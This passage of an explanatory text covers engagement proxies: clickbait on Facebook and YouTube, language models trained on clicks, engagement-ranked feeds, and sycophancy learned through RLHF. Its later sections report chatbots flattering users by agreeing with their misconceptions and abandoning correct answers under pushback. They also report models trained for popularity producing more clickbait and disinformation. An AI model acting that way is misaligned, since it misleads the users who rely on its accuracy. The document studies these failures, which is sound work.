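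Facebook also compared the number of clicks on a link with the number of people who liked, commented on or shared it. If many people clicked and few reacted, the article had probably disappointed them. A short article that people liked could still do well on this measure, but it counts against articles that people value in private. Someone who reads about treatment for alcoholism may be very glad she found the article but not want to tell her friends about it. Robertson and colleagues make a related distinction between reading, which is private, and sharing, which people do partly to manage their reputations. An outrageous story might do well on Facebook's measure because people want others to see them condemn it.

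Later changes dealt with part of this problem. Fortune (2016) reported that a 2015 update counted how long users spent reading articles inside the feed, even if they did not like or comment on them. This could capture the interest of users who read without reacting, though it could also count time spent by users who were irritated but read to the end.

In August 2016, Facebook announced further measures against clickbait in another post titled *News Feed FYI*, by Peysakhovich and Hendrix. Poynter (2016) quotes the announcement's definition of clickbait as headlines that "intentionally leave out crucial information" to make people click. This definition concerns only the headline, so it can apply to short and long articles alike. But somebody has to decide which information is crucial, and a film critic who leaves the ending out of a headline isn't misleading anyone. Facebook had avoided such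 judgements in 2014 because, as Nieman Lab pointed out, it did not demote links for their wording. Nieman Lab also quoted the journalist Charlie Warzel's joke that "clickbait" had come to mean things he didn't like.

*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* credits Facebook with largely solving the problem by using reading time to measure regret, and reports that Upworthy's business collapsed afterwards. It dates the change to November 2013, nine months before the 2014 announcement. The collapse suggests that Upworthy's traffic depended heavily on how Facebook ranked links, but it is weaker evidence that readers became more satisfied. Facebook returned to the subject in 2016, which suggests that the problem was not fully solved.

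### YouTube moves from views to watch time

YouTube had already had the same problem with video. Its recommendations had aimed to increase views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. YouTube explained its response in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post that Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August 2012. The post gives revealing thumbnails as an example of how videos attracted clicks.

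Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, described the problem again in a 2021 post on the company's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. He imagined a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that shows the match, but the video turns out to be someone talking about it in a bedroom, and the next recommendation is no better. YouTube counts six views if the fan opens five such videos before finding the footage, but only one if the footage comes up straight away. A system that maximises views can therefore score higher by failing to show people what they want.

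YouTube's new measure was how much a recommendation increased the time a viewer spent on the site, including time on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow. Business Insider dates the change to 15 March and reports that watch time rose while the number of visitors stayed the same. These results fit the tennis example, in which better recommendations lead to fewer clicks. They do not prove that viewers were more satisfied, because a system optimized for watch time will usually increase it.

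A decision to keep watching is better informed than a click because the viewer has seen part of the video, so watch time exposes misleading thumbnails. But people can also keep watching something they would rather not. Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Watch time thus replaced errors caused by missing information with errors caused by temptation, like the one that sent Alice into the donut shop. Temptation matters even more in a feed that people scroll on impulse. YouTube's 2012 post also noted that more viewing gave its partners more chances to earn revenue. That revenue could rise whether or not viewers welcomed the extra viewing.

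Video length also makes viewing time harder to interpret. Tubefilter (2021) reports that a user asked Goodrow whether it was better for someone to watch two and a half minutes of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. The viewer spends more time on the ten-minute video but watches a smaller share of it. Goodrow replied that it depended on which video the viewer was likely to find more satisfying, and he ranked satisfaction second only to responsibility among the system's aims.

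To measure satisfaction, YouTube asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars. Most views were never rated, so YouTube trained a model on the ratings it received and used it to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. It kept some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

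Unlike watch time, these ratings can identify an hour that someone watched and regretted. But the answers held back to test the predictions come only from people who fill in surveys, so they can't show whether the predictions are right for people who never do. A viewer can also be satisfied because a video has misled her. Goodrow gave the example of someone who is very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. An immediate rating would miss this mistake, because the viewer would have to learn that the claim was false before she could regret watching. Chatbot developers face a similar problem when users rate advice before acting on it.

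YouTube therefore supplemented viewer satisfaction with the judgements of human evaluators, who assessed whether videos were inaccurate or misleading, among other things. It trained classifiers on these judgements and used the classifiers to demote such videos. This corrects for viewers who are satisfied with a video that misinforms them, but it replaces their preferences with the evaluators' view of what is good for them or for society. An evaluator's mistake can hide a video from viewers who would have endorsed it even with all the facts.

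Goodrow wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them unrestricted. The increase is small and the figure comes from the company, but it suggests that some videos that attracted clicks were displacing ones people would have watched for longer. In research by the Mozilla Foundation, people said they had watched videos they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. They called some of these clickbait and others guilty pleasures.

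### Language models trained on clicks

A ranking system can only promote clickbait that somebody has written, but a language model trained on clicks can write its own. Such training needs only a reward model that predicts which text people will click. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, showed that such a predictor is easy to build. They took 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates and asked a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, which of the two it would click. It chose the headline with more clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After they trained it on clicks from earlier tests, which took 43 minutes on one Apple computer, it chose correctly 86.5% of the time. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, reached 72.1%.

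The untrained model preferred headlines with question marks, but readers clicked on them less. In one pair of headlines about Batman's mental health, the statement had a click rate of 1.20% and the question had 0.27%, yet both the untrained Qwen model and Opus chose the question. Training on clicks corrected this error, but it did not correct any mistake in what is inferred about people from their clicks.

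Jung and An also tried to predict watch time on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Their trained model, given just the captions of two videos, identified the one a user had watched for more than about 18 seconds, or to the end, only 56.2% of the time. Part of the difference from the headline results probably comes from the data, since the headline pairs were the clearest ones available. But the difference may also arise because people decide whether to click from the text they see beforehand, and whether to keep watching from the video itself, which the caption only partly describes.

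Meta trained a model to write ads for clicks and tested it with real advertisers, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. The developers started from ads that had run with several texts but the same picture and target audience. They labelled the text with the higher click rate as preferred and used these pairs for RLHF, so thousands of Facebook users took the place of each paid rater. The developers added a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

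For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers used either this model, AdLlama, or one that had only learned to imitate selected ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% for this increase. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked its proposals.

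Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not purchases. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy, chosen because purchases are rarer and give a noisier signal. If the extra clicks came from people who would never buy, the advertiser gained little and those people lost some time. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which may have kept out false claims, but their approval is no evidence that the people who clicked were glad they did. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise aims for a higher click rate than text written by people gets.

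Such training has produced recognisable clickbait headlines. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after standard fine-tuning on the results of headline tests, the share of a model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary. An increase of about sixty times is far out of proportion to the effect that Robertson and colleagues found for a negative word, so the training seems to have made the model overuse words that give only a modest advantage. Readers in the original tests saw such words only occasionally, so the data do not show how they would respond if nearly half of all headlines contained "shocking". *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) adds that models fine-tuned on Upworthy data can learn spurious patterns, which accompany success without causing it.

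The marketing researcher K. Sudhir presented a fix for this drift in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why* (2026). The model forms hypotheses about why some headlines do better, checks them, and uses those that hold up to guide what it learns from the tests. This could stop it from repeating a single word that happened to do well. The goal is still engagement, however. One of the example explanations in *From What Works to Why It Works* is the "curiosity gap", the withholding of information that Facebook had set out to discourage, so a model that learns why clickbait works might still write it, but with more variety.

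Pressure to win an audience can also affect whether a text is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 readers with different personalities and chose between pairs of posts, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winning posts. When the training also used the readers' comments, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning about 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

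Training for popularity therefore did not always make posts less truthful. The choices between posts also came from GPT-4o mini playing characters, not from real readers, and Jung and An's results show how poorly a language model's answers can match what people click. The only test with people used Llama's sales pitches. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, without having received the product, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

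*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) aims to make headlines attractive without exaggerating. One scoring model steers the language model writing the headline towards engaging wording, another steers it away from clickbait, and an editor can adjust the weight of each. The clickbait scorer was trained on ordinary headlines and exaggerated versions written by a language model, so it mainly detects a style. It would probably flag the word "shocking", but it might well miss a sober headline that promised something the article didn't contain, which would disappoint readers just as much.

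## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Ruth can scroll through a social media feed without clicking on anything, so the service learns mainly from how long she stays and which posts she likes, shares, replies to or lingers on. A feed ranked by engagement puts the posts most likely to get such reactions at the top. Misleading headlines matter less here than when posts are ranked by clicks, because Ruth usually sees a post before she reacts to it. But she may scroll for longer than she would have chosen to, and the posts she reacts to most may be ones she would rather not see.

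### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model from their comparison of platforms to a host refilling a bowl of crisps. Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also looks ahead, as Beth did when she avoided the donut shop, and doesn't open the app if it expects the visit to leave the user worse off.

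The platform sees only how long each visit lasts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it sincerely wants its users to be happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour and not from the pursuit of advertising revenue. Four quantities describe a user's visit:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead of reading one more post, such as sleeping.
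- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Those extra posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost it W each. Adding the two phases together gives:

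Posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1 and Ruth's feed starts with the values in the first row below. The other rows show three ways the platform could double the length of her visits. The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the two equations.

| Feed | p | q | v | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
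| Starting feed | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More worthwhile posts | 0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 10 | 21 |
| More moreish posts | 5/6 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded posts | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

The more worthwhile posts are like salad. Guests who finish a bowl probably want more, and a host who refills it does them good. The moreish posts are like crisps, which guests keep eating after they would have liked to stop. The padded posts keep Ruth on the platform without tempting her, because she takes longer to get what she came for, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A platform that measures only the length of her visits can't tell which of the three changes it has made.

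Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, the feed that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than another available feed only if it is more moreish or holds her interest for longer with less valuable posts. They also proved that if none of the available posts is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one for the user.

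If a platform keeps making its feed more moreish, engagement rises until the user leaves. If p rises to 0.9 in Ruth's starting feed, she reads 14 posts per visit and her net benefit falls to 1. Just above 0.91, her net benefit becomes negative and she stops opening the app, so her engagement drops from 15 posts per visit to none.

However, people often enjoy the posts that grip them, so making posts less moreish is not always an improvement. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p. Ruth then gets her highest net benefit, 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and she reads about six posts. With p at zero she would never scroll longer than she wanted to, but her net benefit would be only 10. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.94, and she would read nearly 20 posts for no net benefit.

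The same change to a feed can therefore help or harm, depending on what the feed contains. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as a post that has low value, appeals little to the impulsive self and does nothing to satisfy the reflective self. In the feed where p is 0.9, replacing a tenth of the posts with worthless reminders would shorten Ruth's visits from 14 posts to about 10 and raise her net benefit from 1 to 5.2. In the starting feed, the same reminders would only annoy her, and her net benefit would fall from 10 to 9.4.

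A platform needs information besides engagement to find out which kind of feed it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the posts are probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask users how long they want to spend on it and compare their answers with the time they actually spend.

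### Time that people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) made a similar comparison, but they let people act on their wishes as well as state them. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. Before the experiment, they averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The estimates cover all six together, so they include some browsing unrelated to social media.

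A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. Any change took effect the next day, so people chose their limits before the temptation arose. When they reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Most of the group could postpone the block, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

Nobody paid the participants to use the limits, but 89% at some point set limits below their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. The group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than participants without the limits, a reduction of 16%. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. These choices are hard to explain if people wanted to spend every minute they spent on the apps.

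However, the surveys encouraged people to set limits and guided them through choosing them. Allcott and colleagues expect just offering the feature would have had less effect. Few people use the limits that phones and apps already offer, although that may be because they are hidden in menus. Asking for a limit also takes foresight. Participants without the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. That error is small, so most of them were closer to Beth, who foresaw her lapses, than to Alice, who didn't.

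Allcott and colleagues also tested whether use creates a habit, which the model of crisps and salad leaves out. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the others did, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the desire to use them.

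Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They calculated this with an economic model, and it is larger than the 22-minute reduction they measured from the limits because the model includes habit. In the model, each unwanted hour today makes people want more time on the apps tomorrow, so removing self-control problems permanently would reduce use by more than a few weeks of limits did. The calculation depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. It also assumes that the limits removed the self-control problem entirely. This last assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since people who postponed their limits may have been giving in to temptation.

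Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A service that discounted everyone's viewing time by 31% would misjudge both groups.

Even people who overuse an app may gain from it. If 31% of the posts Ruth read in her starting feed were unwanted, she would read about seven posts instead of five, and her net benefit would fall from 10 to 7.8. This is only an illustration, because the two models define impulse differently, but Allcott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks and cite estimates that the total value people get from social media is far larger. Participants who were paid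 to cut back reported better concentration, but not significantly more happiness or less anxiety.

Allcott and colleagues recruited their sample through advertisements on the apps they studied, early in the coronavirus pandemic. When they reweighted it to resemble American adults in general, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. They could not adjust for later changes, such as the growth of short-video feeds, which are now far more common and may be harder to put down.

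The brief also proposes a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A feature is engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. This is the distinction between crisps and salad in a form an experiment could test. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on it. Limits on whole apps can't provide that evidence because, like deleting an account, they affect wanted and unwanted posts alike.

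### What Twitter users wanted to see

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with both sets mixed together in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

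Recent tweets in chronological order are a fair comparison for the engagement-ranked feed because both reflect whom a person chooses to follow. Somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them. If the engagement-ranked feed is angrier, the extra anger comes from the ranking.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so revealed preference favoured it. Stated preference favoured it only slightly, with participants saying they wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones. For political tweets, they preferred those in the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations.

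The tweets in the engagement-ranked feed were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers thought less of their political opponents after reading them. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious than after reading the chronological tweets, but a little happier too. The readers' own politics may have affected how they judged a tweet's tone, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

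A chronological feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post often. The study's preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), lists the accounts that gained and lost most from the engagement ranking. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the engagement-ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, and the New York Times 394 fewer. Some of that drop may be because news organisations post all day. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, gained the most, with 1,236 more appearances, and the next largest gain was 144. His fame may explain part of that gap, but its size is a reason not to attribute every effect of the ranking to what users engaged with.

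### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed for each participant. They ranked the twenty or so tweets the person had rated by how much the person wanted to see them and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one.

Nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Compared with the engagement ranking, the third feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A platform that ranked posts this way might please its users while showing them less of what their opponents think.

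Whether that is a failure depends on what the ranking is for. An earlier study of Facebook, discussed by Milli and colleagues, found that engagement ranking showed people more from their own racial or religious group and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and they suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. If so, a feed full of political allies could match what people endorse and still be bad for public debate.

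The researchers also tried a compromise. When a participant wanted to see several tweets equally, the researchers chose the ones without hostility towards the other side rather than choosing at random. The resulting feed contained much less hostility and did not increase readers' exposure to their own side. But the researchers, not the users, chose the rule, so it has the same drawback as YouTube's use of evaluators.

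These comparisons used only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. With more to choose from, people might have found civil posts by opponents that they wanted to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A working platform would have answers to such questions for only a tiny share of posts and would have to predict the rest, as YouTube did with its star ratings. It might also lose advertising revenue if people spent less time on the site. Milli and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment by Piccardi and others on the same site, in which demoting posts hostile to the other side did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

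### Replies and the ranking on X

Twitter, now called X, still ranks posts in its "For You" feed by predicted engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the feed estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways and gives each kind of reaction a weight. A predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. That figure comes from code Twitter published in 2023, and X may have changed the weights since.

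The weight on replies matters because people often reply to posts that they dislike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ruth will like a friend's photograph of his garden and a 0.1% chance that she will reply to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photograph scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. An insulting post about her town has a 1% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.28. The feed ranks the insulting post higher, although Ruth is ten times as likely to like the photograph.

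Epstein and colleagues tested whether X's ranking promotes the values its users hold. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked the users about their own values, and used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring. They then compared the order of the users' values with the order found in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted were slightly opposed to the users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

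Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, but replies fitted them much less well (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with posts that offend them, the system learns to predict more replies, and it then shows them more such posts. The evidence for this loop is limited to 961 reactions from 149 people, fewer than 7% of which were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

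A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence than the answers Milli and colleagues collected, because Epstein and colleagues did not ask people whether they wanted to see each post. Someone who cares most about kindness may sensibly want to read about crime in her town, but a post about crime would count as a mismatch.

### Choosing a feed for someone else

A ranking based on what people say they want depends on accurate answers, and people may claim to want serious news because it sounds respectable. The Twitter audit provides some evidence that its participants answered honestly. If they had been trying to look good, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side, but they didn't.

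In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce the problem by asking people to choose for someone else. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news, and compared the quality of news participants said they wanted with the quality of the posts they engaged with in a social media mock-up. The researchers measured quality by the source's reliability rating from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Participants said they wanted good information but often engaged with unreliable sources. When asked why, they blamed feeds that put engagement first.

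Twenty of the participants then played the designer of a recommendation system in interviews. Each chose posts for an invented person, based on the values they thought that person held. They had less reason to show off their own taste, because the feed was not for them. They rated these feeds as more satisfying and of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement.

The participants prioritized accuracy and a range of views, but they also included posts that the invented person would find entertaining or relevant, and they considered that person's social relationships. This makes the results more believable, since people who only wanted to impress an interviewer could have picked the most reliable sources every time.

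Still, choosing for others introduces another bias. Parents often serve their children more vegetables than they eat themselves, and a young adult may give a stranger a more wholesome feed than she would want to read. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, and their satisfaction with the feed did not come from scrolling through it every evening.

Kim and colleagues studied 20 people, all of whom had a gap between their stated and revealed preferences. They were not trying to measure how common the gap is, and they deliberately excluded the four people who passed the other checks but showed no gap. The study can therefore suggest what people would put in a better feed, but not how many people want one.

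### Judging a feed by whether people return

Surveys take users' time, and most users ignore them. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring what users value from when they come back. Kleinberg and colleagues had modelled a user as either continuing to visit or quitting. Agarwal and colleagues let the frequency of visits rise and fall with the user's experience. They assume that a visit full of tempting posts may bring someone back soon afterwards but that this effect fades quickly, whereas a worthwhile visit makes her more likely to return for a long time afterwards.

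They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks. A user has a base rate of visits, and every past visit adds to it:

Added rate = a₁b₁·exp(−b₁t) + a₂b₂·exp(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since that visit. The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the reflective pull. The values a₁ and a₂ are the average number of further visits that each pull directly triggers, and they depend on how well the posts in that visit suited the user's impulsive and reflective sides. The values b₁ and b₂ set how quickly the pulls fade, and b₁ is larger because the impulsive pull fades faster.

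Suppose time is measured in days, with b₁ = 4, b₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.25. Right after a visit, the impulsive pull adds 1 visit a day to Ruth's rate and the reflective pull adds 0.25. A day later, the impulsive pull adds 0.02 and the reflective pull adds 0.09. If Ruth tends to reopen the app within hours of seeing celebrity feuds but keeps returning for days after seeing documentaries, the platform can infer that she values the documentaries more, even if she spends longer on the feuds.

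Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a platform could recover both sets of tastes under certain conditions. The two pulls must fade at different speeds, the posts must be varied enough to tell the tastes apart, and what the feed shows must not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds may well break the last condition, since they learn from each visit and adjust what they show on the next.

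The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes they had set. With more data, the estimates came closer to the true tastes. Ranking by the estimated reflective tastes gave users the highest benefit possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement gave them little more than half as much, even when their impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted only slightly. The method could not separate impulse from reflective taste when the pull of each faded equally fast.

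The simulations also used far more data than any one person produces. The test of fading speeds used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine the records of similar users, though it would have to know which users were similar.

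They acknowledged that they had not tested the model in a real-world setting. But its central assumption has some support from platforms. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. This suggests that people tend to return to feeds they say they value.

However, evidence on habit suggests that the effects of impulsive use may not fade quickly. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, three weeks of lower use still affected behaviour several weeks later. If Ruth's late-night scrolling has become a habit, she may return every evening for months, and the method would count those visits as evidence that she values the feed. Agarwal and colleagues say that they did not model this kind of long-term addictive behaviour. They also warn against simply maximising the number of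 daily users, because a platform could do that with posts moreish enough to keep people coming back.

People may also return to a platform they wish did not exist. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues describes research by Bursztyn and others on users who stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends. Such a user has good reasons for every visit, and may choose each one on reflection, but she would still be happier if everyone left at once. A platform could not learn this from records of when she returns.

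## Sycophancy learned from paid raters' comparisons

Clicks, viewing time and return visits come from people using a service for themselves. Chatbot developers also learn from paid raters, who read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Raters are working rather than scrolling late at night, and they read both answers before choosing, so they avoid the errors that feeds and clickbait cause. They may still favour an answer because it agrees with whoever asked the question.

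Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. One answer tells her she is basically right, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat. The first answer is sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or sound judgement don't support it. If raters pick such answers often enough, RLHF will train the chatbot to agree with users.

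### What raters rewarded in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 did so 86% of the time. The chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Newer models have replaced all five, but later work still builds on the study's findings about raters.

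That evidence comes from 15,000 comparisons in a dataset that Anthropic used to train its models to be helpful. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

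Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though an authoritative tone predicted them better in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with the largest such advantage would win 56% of its comparisons with an otherwise equal one, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24.

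However, answers to Ruth's question can't differ only in whether they agree with her, because the agreeing answer is false. The raters also favored truthfulness, so when the user is wrong, agreement and truthfulness pull their ratings in opposite directions, and the regression doesn't show which effect is stronger in a given case.

Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. But among the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

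These figures don't show how often a reward model prefers ordinary flattery, because Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts and did not select the corrections this way. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for explanation. A few of the hardest misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

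When crowd-workers compared answers that agreed with a misconception with corrections that included explanations, they tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them. They also could not look anything up. Their mistakes probably came from not knowing the facts and finding a false answer convincing. Taking a majority vote among more people helps only when most of them can tell which answer is right.

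Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger N optimises more strongly for reward. Using the Claude 2 reward model to select from up to 32 answers made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the text it scored.

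Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model's comments on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user claimed to like it, and it repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage. Sharma and colleagues concluded that raters' preferences were one of several causes.

### When training increases agreement

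Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when optimising a reward makes sycophancy more common and when it makes it rarer. For the idealised form of RLHF described earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(strength × score), Shapira and colleagues showed that the share of answers agreeing with a false belief changes by exactly

Cov(agreement, exp(strength × score)) / (the average of exp(strength × score))

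Agreement is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects her. The covariance and the average are over the answers the original model would give. If agreeing answers get larger multipliers, on average, than corrections do, the covariance is positive and training makes the policy more sycophantic. If the covariance is negative, training makes the policy less sycophantic.

The same result is easier to calculate in another form. Let p be the share of answers that agreed before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for agreeing answers and corrections. Then

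New share = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

In an invented example, raters compare many mixed pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction, and choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of about 0.5. Suppose all agreeing answers have the same score, all corrections score 0.5 less, and the original model agrees with 40% of false premises. At strength 1, the ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the policy agrees with (0.40 × 1.65)/(0.40 × 1.65 + 0.60), or 52%, of false premises. At strength 4, the ratio is exp(2), or 7.4, and the policy agrees with 83%.

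The change also depends on how often the original model agreed with false premises. If it had agreed with only 2% of them, the same reward would take it to 3% at strength 1 and 13% at strength 4. If it had never agreed, the reward would not change that. A model that reliably answers correctly is therefore partly protected against a biased reward, though less so as training strength increases.

When training is weak, only the average scores matter. Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the corrections. The change in the share that agrees is then approximately

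strength × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap

At strength 0.1, the policy's agreement with false premises in the example rises by 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, to about 41%.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

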